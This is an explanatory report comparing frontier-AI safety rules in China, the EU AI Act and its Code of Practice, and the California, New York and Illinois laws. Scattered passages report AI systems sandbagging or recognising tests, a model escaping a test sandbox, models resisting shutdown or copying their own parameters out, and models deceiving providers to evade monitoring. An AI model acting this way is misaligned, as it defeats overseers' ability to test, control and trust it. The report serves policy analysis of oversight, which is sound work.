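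The most important document in preparation is a compulsory national standard for AI agent safety. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Compulsory standards bind companies, unlike those marked with a T. If this one covers agents that evade human control, providers will have a binding technical requirement on a subject for which the only instruction in TC260-003 is to "exercise caution".

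TC260 also set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Its chair, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating frontier risks in advance. In April the committee published six priorities for new standards:

- the grading of AI applications by risk;
- the maturity of companies' security;
- human-like interaction services, for which China has separate rules;
- agents;
- safeguards;
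- data protection.

None of the six is specifically about weapons or malware, although standards on grading and safeguards could include them.

A general AI law is much less certain. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said at the United Nations in August 2026 that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. Two groups of legal scholars have been writing their own drafts. The group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants developers to monitor and assess the risk of catastrophic crises caused by loss of control or by failures that spread from one system to another. The group at the China University of Political Science and Law wants the law to specify who is accountable for extreme risks.

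Such provisions would bring China close to the EU's approach, but they are academic proposals, not government bills. In spring 2026, AI Safety in China wrote that it was unclear whether a general law would come at all. Its list of briefs shows that experts were still producing drafts in October and that China had new export controls on AI by the end of that month. AI Safety in China described the controls as "not the end of open weight" models.

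| Document | Date | What it contains on severe risks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | July 2023 | Safety assessment and filing for public services | Binding |
| TC260-003 | February 2024 | One sentence on long-term risks, malware and weapons, with no test | Recommended |
| Governance Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | September 2024, 2025 and 2026 | Descriptions of severe risks and suggested countermeasures | Recommended |
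| GB/T 45654-2025 | In force since November 2025 | No mention of long-term risks, malware or weapons | Recommended |
| Policy on agents | May 2026 | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | Recommended |
| CAC official's statement | September 2026 | Warning about models that escape test environments | No legal force |
| Agent-safety standard | In drafting | Not yet settled | Planned, would be binding |
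| General AI law | Under study | Scholars propose duties on catastrophic risk | Uncertain |

### Censorship tool or safety lever?

The written tests support the view that China's system is mainly about political content. TC260-003 recommends that a provider's keyword list contain at least 200 entries for each of the eight political risks and 100 for each of the nine types of discrimination, but it suggests no number for the other 14 risks. The questions a model should refuse have to cover only those 17 political and discrimination risks. In the general question bank, the same 17 account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the document recommends for particular risks. All the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that content control would also be central to the officials' own tests.

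On this view, a successful filing shows that a chatbot avoids sensitive statements about Chinese politics, but not whether it can help someone grow a pathogen. The removal of the clause in 2024 fits this view well. The frameworks are harder to explain, because a government that cared only about censorship would have little reason to keep writing about models that resist being shut down.

Bit Wise suggests that a licensing system like China's could become a more powerful tool for governing frontier risks. Chinese officials use a model before its release and can send it back as often as they like, whereas the EU code and California's SB 53 let the provider judge whether a model is ready. The CAC would probably not need a new law for this. It could add questions about pathogens and malware to its own tests and refuse to accept any model that answered them.

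Some of the necessary tests already exist in China. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its AI safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, and the academy does not decide on filings.

Another limit is that the filing applies only to services open to the public in China. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch abroad first while they wait for a decision at home. Officials with a test account see the finished service, including its filters, but many Chinese companies also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without those filters.

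In 2024 a lawyer said the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering thorough reviews only for high-risk models. Fewer, deeper reviews would suit frontier risks better than a quick check of every chatbot. Even a thorough review could miss a model that behaves well because it recognises the test, as some models in Framework 3.0 did. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the British AI Security Institute's sandbox.

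The two views are compatible because officials have the power to stop a dangerous model, but the available evidence suggests that they have used it mainly to control speech. That evidence is more than two years old, and the authorities publish neither their tests nor their reasons for sending a model back. They may since have begun to ask providers about malware and weapons during filing without telling the public.

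## What does the European Union require for models with systemic risk?

Chinese officials try out a chatbot before the public can use it. The EU has no such test. Article 55 of the AI Act instead gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties, which the provider carries out itself and for which it answers to the AI Office. As the European Commission summarises them, the provider must:

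- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and up-to-date tools, including documented adversarial testing such as red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, without undue delay;
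- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These duties add to those in Article 53 for providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there before it releases the model.

Article 55 does not list the risks to assess, set an acceptable level of risk or give a deadline in days for incident reports. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies most of that detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission says more than 1,400 people and organisations took part.

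### When the duties apply

The duties last for the model's whole life, which the European Commission counts from the start of the large pre-training run. This is the main stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. A provider therefore has to assess systemic risk while the model is still in training. Anything the same company later develops from that run, including a retrained version, counts as the same model.

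Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. These include several well-known models. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the code's safety chapter, includes a July 2025 statement in which the lead drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk.

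The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, left these dates unchanged. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, whereas a model poses systemic risk because of what it can do, whatever its use. The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

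### The safety framework

Suppose a company plans a model that will be much better than its last at finding software flaws. If the company follows the code, it starts with a safety framework that covers all its models with systemic risk.

The deadline for completing the framework depends on when the company notifies the Commission. If the company learns on 1 March that its training run will cross the EU's compute threshold, it has until 15 March to notify. Under the code, it then has four more weeks, until 12 April, to complete the framework. The framework must also be ready at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

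The framework describes the company's risk tiers and the safeguards each would require. It also sets when during training the company will run quick tests, such as each time training compute reaches a certain amount. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, a company that expects its models to find and exploit software flaws unaided within a year must record that estimate and the assumptions behind it, which gives it time to prepare the safeguards.

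The company must also name the people responsible. The code presumes that a large company has done this properly if:

- a committee of the board oversees risk management;
- the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates;
- another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors them;
- an internal audit function checks whether the whole arrangement is adequate.

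The separation exists because an executive under pressure to release a model is poorly suited to be the only judge of its safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) compares this arrangement with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist for it.

At least once a year after release, the company must review whether the framework still suits its models and whether the company has followed it. The review must list every departure from the framework and the reason for each. A serious incident or a material change in how the company develops its models can require an earlier review.

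### Which risks the provider must assess

Every signatory with a model in this class must assess four risks:

| Risk | What the code means by it |
|---|---|
| CBRN | The model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making a weapon much easier to develop |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | The model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure |
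| Harmful manipulation | The model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes no equivalent to harmful manipulation. The AI Act covers chatbots that deceive or manipulate individual users under separate rules.

The provider then looks for other systemic risks by listing possible dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code suggests many candidates, including major accidents, harm to mental health, environmental damage and the concentration of power. The provider must also consider relevant information from the AI Office and the Act's scientific panel.

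A danger on this list counts as a systemic risk only if it meets the AI Act's definition. Other features, such as speed and irreversibility, inform the analysis but are not essential.

The definition requires that the risk be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which leaves a lot of room for argument. A provider might accept that its chatbot could harm users' mental health but argue that this risk is not specific to advanced capabilities because much weaker models could do the same. It would have to describe its reasoning to the AI Office. In its August 2026 statement, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights alongside the four compulsory risks, which suggests that it expects providers to look beyond those four.

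### Testing and estimating

For each risk, the provider gathers general evidence, such as past incidents and expert opinion, and then tests the model. The code requires the tests to be scientifically sound, which means the results must be accurate within the test, indicate how the model would behave outside it, and be reproducible by other people.

The hardest part is finding out the most the model can do. In the example of the software flaws, a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Testers therefore need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must also give the model tools and instructions at least as good as those the expected attackers would have, and use methods that reduce the chance that the model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly.

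The company must then test the safeguards separately, including against jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) and fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. The model report compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model's full capabilities without them. The AI Office needs this comparison to tell whether the risk is low because the model is weak or because the safeguards work.

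Under the code, it is also appropriate to give testers at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. That is a long time for a company trying to release before a competitor, but the provider can reuse earlier results that still apply.

Assessment continues after a model is released. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed this stage with the Signatory Taskforce, a group of companies that have signed the code. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German trade publication Digital Magazin, the office explained that monitoring after release can include an analysis of how people use the model, which can feed into the risk assessment. For the company in the example, records of users trying to break into networks could show more about the danger than a test on artificial targets.

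### When outsiders must test the model

Under the code, independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to the provider's own tests. They may not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and they must be free to reach their own conclusions. They need expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models, and the provider must give them adequate access, information and time.

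Experts largely support such a requirement. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed specialists before the code was complete. Depending on the type of risk, between 62% and 87% of them agreed that independent audits before deployment would effectively reduce that risk. Almost all (98%) considered such audits technically feasible.

Under one of two exceptions, a provider may do without external evaluators if it starts looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter a great deal, because the Commission's guidelines acknowledge that external evaluation is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. The AI Office has since held a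 workshop on how to judge evaluators' qualifications and independence, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The office also asked about external evaluations in its first formal requests for information, in August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

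The other exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The provider compares its new model with an older reference model whose workings it knows well. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- it raises no materially different way for the harm to occur;
- it scores no higher on short tests of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk;
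- there is no other reason to think it materially riskier.

The comparison applies to each risk separately. If a company releases a smaller model with no more biological knowledge than its predecessor but better hacking ability, the company may skip the external tests for biological weapons but not those for cyber offence.

The provider also doesn't have to give outsiders access to a qualifying model after release for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates of the model report. The provider must still identify the risks and give the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later proves unsuitable, the provider has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

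A weakness of this exception is that a company can justify a lighter assessment by comparing its model to one that was never fully assessed. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but a model released before the code was published in July 2025 can qualify without it if the company has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The effect is limited because the newest frontier models generally score higher than those of early 2025 and so do not qualify for the exception.

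After releasing a model that does not qualify, the provider must also give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model's most capable version, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider may not retaliate against researchers who follow the code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

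### Deciding whether to proceed

The provider then compares the results with its risk tiers. For the four compulsory risks, it must use tiers based on capability. In the software example, one tier might be "helps a skilled attacker work faster" and a higher one "breaks into well-defended networks without expert help". For other risks, the provider may use different criteria if tiers do not suit them. It must judge both each risk separately and the model's combined risk.

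The decision covers development and use as well as sale. If the company finds during training that the risk is unacceptable, the code requires it to make the risk acceptable before continuing. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it.

Safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them and suit the way the company releases the model. Training a model to refuse requests for attack programs can work reasonably well when the company runs the model on its own servers, where the company can also watch for misuse. This training protects much less once anyone can download the parameters and fine-tune the refusals away.

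The code also recommends giving users access in stages as a safeguard. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) gives the example of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic restricted it to selected partners to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare, but cited the danger, not EU law, as its reason.

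### Protecting the model from theft

A thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the provider's filters. The code therefore requires the provider to decide which attackers its security must stop. At a minimum, it must stop a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have extensive tools but no access to the company.

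The provider must also guard against insider threats, including the possibility that the model copies its own parameters to an outside server. Its measures should include a register of every device that stores the parameters, encryption, background checks on staff and sandboxes around the model. The provider can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

A foreign intelligence service could spend far more than €1 million on an attack. The code requires protection against "other expected threat actors", so a provider that expects such an attack has to plan for it, even though the code does not name states as attackers.

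The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download. Somebody who wants a dangerous model would have little reason to steal the less capable one. As the best open-weight models improve, more closed models will fall under this exemption.

### The model report

The provider uses the model report to justify releasing the model. Besides the test results, the report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, how the provider reached that decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It also includes any available reports from external evaluators and describes how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months.

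The provider must also state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The company in the example might argue that its model is safe because a filter blocks almost all requests for attack programs. If somebody publishes an easy way to bypass the filter, that argument fails and the company has to update the report.

The company must give the AI Office the report by the day the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with its main justification without delay. The company normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the original reasoning, for example by giving the model powerful new tools, it must repeat the assessment and update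 the report before releasing the change.

The public sees much less. The code requires the company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the company may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if disclosed.

### Serious incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code turns this into deadlines, which run from the time the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

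| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

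The duty to report applies even if the model caused the harm only indirectly, or if the company only reasonably suspects that it did. If criminals use the model to write malware that irreversibly shuts down a power grid, the company has two days to file an initial report after learning of the model's part in the attack. The report says what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. A full analysis of the causes can follow.

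The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution, but the code sets no limit on how long resolving the incident may take.

A company does not have to file an incident report for a near miss, such as when a sandbox stops a model's attempt to copy its parameters to an outside server. But the company may have to revise its model report, because the attempt could undermine its argument that the risk is acceptable.

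### Who signed the code

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that had signed the whole code as of September 2026. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

Fewer companies have to follow the safety procedure than signed the code, because many signatories build specialised or modest models. The chapter's lead drafters expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties.

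Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025). Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta said the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI. The best-known Chinese developers are not on the list of signatories either, including Zhipu AI, which had joined the Seoul commitments a year earlier.

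Companies that refuse to sign the code of practice still have the four duties of Article 55. They must tell the AI Office what measures they have taken and explain why these are adequate. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing their measures with the code's. Meta, for example, would not be bound by the code's two-day deadline for reporting incidents at power plants, but it would have to show that it reports them without undue delay. A procedure that took much longer than two days would be hard to defend.

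A non-signatory can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the provider works. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the code, and it may reduce a signatory's fine because of commitments the signatory has carried out. These advantages make the code less voluntary in practice than its name suggests, although the European Commission (2025) says a signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office must review the code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version.

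### Is this self-regulation?

Because the provider sets its own limits, the procedure looks like self-regulation. A company that has finished a model while a rival is about to release one has a strong reason to set the limit just above what its own model can do. The code requires a tier that the model has not reached, but a company can meet this requirement by adding a more extreme tier.

The main defence against lax criteria is that the AI Office does not have to accept the ones a company sets. The provider has to justify its criteria in writing, and Article 55 obliges it to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A company could therefore follow a lax framework perfectly and still break the Act. In California, by contrast, the state mainly enforces what the company has promised. Christoph (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*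 that the AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in the most serious cases, have it withdrawn from the market. Christoph also warns that the system could produce paperwork without useful information about safety.

The AI Office has already tried to limit one kind of lenient criterion, the "marginal risk" clauses in some companies' frameworks. These let a provider discount a danger that other companies' models already pose. If every company did this, each could use the others' models to justify its own while the total danger grew. Digital Magazin reports that in July 2026 the office told signatories they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

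The defence is weaker on timing, because the code does not require the office's approval before release. The office may receive a new framework only about a week before the model goes on the market, and the model report only on the day of release. The office encourages companies to talk to it informally during training, but a company that doesn't can release its model before discussing any disagreements with the office.

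The office also needs enough experts to challenge a company's reasoning. The chapter's lead drafters called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit, and Christoph describes the unit responsible for these models as small.

The AI Office has no fixed standard for rejecting a company's criteria. Neither the Act nor the code specifies an acceptable probability of a catastrophe. The code requires state-of-the-art methods, which helps when one company is laxer than its competitors, because the office can compare their frameworks, but helps much less if the whole industry accepts too much risk.

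The decision to release a model can therefore fairly be called self-regulation, but the AI Office can still act afterwards. The office's first requests for information included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Public accounts of its enforcement so far describe only such requests, so it is still unclear how lenient a company's criteria would have to be for the office to reject them.

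## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

The three US state laws require the largest providers to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. Each provider decides how much risk is acceptable. The EU's AI Office can reject the limits a company sets, but the state laws give no official that power. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois copied most of its text. The main differences are that New York has a regulator that can write further rules and that Illinois requires a yearly independent audit.

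### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a single incident involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or loss of control of the model (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

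Serious injuries count as much as deaths, so a gas release that puts 60 people in hospital but kills nobody meets the casualty threshold. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up gradually. If a model defrauded 200,000 people of $10,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, but a court might treat the frauds as thousands of separate incidents. An earlier draft of the bill also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 also does not cover chatbots that harm users one at a time, and other state laws deal with companion chatbots.

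The definition covers a model that helps a person make a weapon, but its most important limit is that it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If criminals use a model to write malware and then direct an attack on a power grid themselves, the attack appears to fall outside the definition, whatever the damage. The July draft would have included such an attack, because it covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

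"Foreseeable" and "material" also leave room for judgement. Michael Borgia, a partner at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, told the Cybersecurity Law Report in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that New York's identical definition lets companies rule out risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable. He saw an advantage in letting companies concentrate on realistic outcomes. But providers have to make this judgement about new AI abilities, with little experience to show which outcomes are realistic.

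### Duties of every frontier provider in California

Some duties apply to anyone who trains a frontier model, even a company with no revenue.

The law requires the provider to publish a "transparency report" by the time it releases the model. A smaller provider's report must give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company, but it doesn't have to mention risk.

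The provider must also report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- somebody gains access to the model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the provider loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury;
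- the model deceives its provider to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the provider has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

Only the last kind of incident, deception by a model, can give the state a warning before anyone is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count, and the provider has to judge whether other deception shows a materially higher risk. The provider doesn't have to report the theft of a model's parameters if no one has yet been injured as a result. The EU code would require a report of such a theft within five days, and California's July draft would also have treated it as a reportable incident.

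Providers may not make materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. A statement made in good faith does not break this rule if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

California also bars providers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a worrying test result must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

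SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large providers. A smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a penalty from it under SB 53. Its employees can still sue it over retaliation.

### Additional duties of large providers

A large provider (annual revenue above $500 million) must also have a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's thresholds and safeguards, and how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law does not require the company to hire outside assessors.

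The company must review the framework every year. When it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently relax a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and explain the change at the end of the month. A signatory of the EU code must send a changed framework to the AI Office within five business days.

A large provider's model report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require it to send the state a fuller version, so the state and the public normally see the same summary. In the EU, the regulator receives a detailed report and the public may see only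 a summary.

Providers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law. The July draft would have made the assessments public. The duty to report on internal use matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it.

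Large providers must also give the employees covered by the special protections an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The person who reports a concern receives monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and senior officers see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

From 1 January 2027 the state will publish yearly reports on safety incidents and on disclosures by employees. It must anonymise and combine the information, and because only a few companies are covered, the reports may be quite vague.

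### What New York changed

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature had agreed to amend it. The bill was stricter than SB 53. It prohibited a large provider from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). AI companies had urged the state to follow SB 53 more closely, according to Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

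The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced the act's provisions with a close copy of California's and removed the ban. These are the main remaining differences between the three laws:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
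| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Ownership disclosure | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the provider knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, even if it is still investigating. This shorter deadline may also speed up reports to California, because a company has little to gain from telling New York about an incident and then waiting twelve more days to tell California.

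A large provider must file a statement of its names, offices, contacts and owners before it may develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a privately held company to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, and many have none. The provider also pays a share of the new office's costs.

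This requirement resembles a licence, since a company may not operate without a current filing. But the statement does not cover a model's dangers, and the act does not let the office refuse a filing because a model is unsafe.

The new office could matter more in the long run because it can adopt rules to implement the act. It may also consider requiring more information, such as what a company did after an incident. California's agency has no such broad power. New York also requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while SB 53 does not include those words. The office could use its rules to clarify how much detail is enough. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Department of Financial Services has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

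### What Illinois added

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and only the safety framework and audit requirements are delayed by a year. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reads it the same way, but other published accounts differ. A report carried by WTOP, a Washington news station, gives 1 January 2028 for the whole law, and a table in the National Law Review (2026) gives that date for incident reports, model reports and whistleblower protection. The statute's threshold for property damage is $1 billion, the same as California's, not the $1 million given in the WTOP report.

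Because the requirements start at different times, a large provider's model report during 2027 must summarise assessments made under its safety framework, even though Illinois does not yet require it to have a framework. This should cause little trouble, because California already requires one.

Illinois protects more whistleblowers than California. It copied California's protections for safety staff and also amended its general whistleblower law to bar employers from punishing any employee who in good faith reports a breach of the act.

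The largest addition is the audit, for which a large provider must each year hire an independent auditor with access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of documents the provider has published with redactions. To protect its secrets, the provider can require the auditor to read the material on its premises and take no copies.

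The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The report must explain any material departures, recommend improvements where the company fell short, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy, from which it may redact sensitive passages.

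Under the statute, the emergency management agency and the attorney general receive an edited copy of the report, although the National Law Review's summary says state officials receive the full one. If they ask for access, the company may still withhold the sensitive passages. The auditor may therefore see evidence of a problem that the officials' copy leaves out.

### Disclosure or fixed limits?

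The states set no acceptable level of risk, so two companies with equally dangerous models can face different limits. Suppose Company A's framework rules out releasing any model that can guide a biology student through making a known pathogen, while Company B's rules out only models that can design new pathogens. Each company builds a model that can do the first but not the second. If Company A releases its model, it breaks its own framework and the state can sue. Company B can release its model lawfully, as long as it reports its assessment honestly and applies the safeguards it promised.

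California's legislators recognized in SB 53 that disclosure would not be enough by itself, writing that safety would depend partly on companies "taking due care". California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, and the first version of New York's law would both have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Both states ended up requiring disclosure instead.

The best argument for that choice is that nobody can yet reliably turn test results into a probability of mass deaths. If the law set a maximum probability, a company could probably meet it by choosing favourable assumptions. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary. Published frameworks and incident reports would give legislators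 better evidence. The ban on false statements and the whistleblower protections make it riskier for a company to mislead legislators.

But the same passage warns that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI abilities improve suddenly. A limit also doesn't have to be a number. Courts already decide whether drivers and doctors have taken reasonable care, and they could do the same for companies that release models. They would have much less guidance, because there are no earlier cases and few settled professional standards. Hochul's complaint about specificity therefore has some merit, although the original bill addressed part of it. The text published by the New York State Senate required a company to describe in detail how it tested for unreasonable risk, including whether people could misuse or modify the model.

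Disclosure also works only if someone reacts to what a company publishes. Customers may leave a company that handles their data badly, but a business that buys a coding assistant has little reason to switch suppliers because the model can provide dangerous information about pathogens. Most of the people at risk are not customers. Pressure would have to come from journalists, investors, employees and legislators, who see only summaries.

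On balance, disclosure is a sensible way to begin while risk is poorly measured, but it is a weak permanent substitute for a limit on risk. None of the laws provides a way to turn what the states learn into such a limit. New York's additional rulemaking power concerns reporting and publication, and California's yearly review covers only which models and companies the law applies to. A ban on unreasonable risk would therefore need new legislation. All three statutes leave existing legal duties in place, so someone injured by a model might still sue for negligence, and the company's published framework could be evidence of which dangers it had foreseen.

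### The dispute over compulsory audits

TechNet, an association of technology executives, opposed the Illinois audit requirement. Its representative Ninia Linero told a legislative committee in May 2026 that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without national standards or certification, according to the WTOP report. Two auditors might then reach opposite conclusions about the same company, and a cautious one might demand measures that no legislature had approved. OpenAI and Anthropic, which will probably have to pay for such audits, still supported the bill.

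The reply to TechNet is that the auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. If a company's framework commits it to three specified tests before release, the auditor can check the records to see whether it ran them, which is much closer to ordinary auditing than to scientific judgement. TechNet's objection is stronger where the company commits only to "appropriate" safeguards, because the auditor must then decide what that means or accept the company's view. Assessing internal controls also requires judgement, though auditors make similar judgements about companies' finances.

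This reply is a substantial concession about what the audit can achieve. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told the same reporters that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. He called the law "a huge step forward" but wanted outsiders to evaluate the risks directly and judge when a model is ready for release. The EU code partly does this by normally requiring external evaluators to test the model, whereas an Illinois auditor may never have to use it.

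There may also be too few auditors. In July 2025, the California committee proposed annual audits of this kind, but only from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final version of SB 53 left them out. Illinois will start its audits in 2028, two years earlier than the committee proposed.

New York's act, as amended, does not require an audit, but accounts of its audit requirements conflict. Cooley writes that the version signed in December 2025 required a yearly audit and that the March amendments removed it, while MultiState writes that the requirement was removed before the bill passed. The WTOP report describes a single audit when a company first becomes large enough for the law to cover it.

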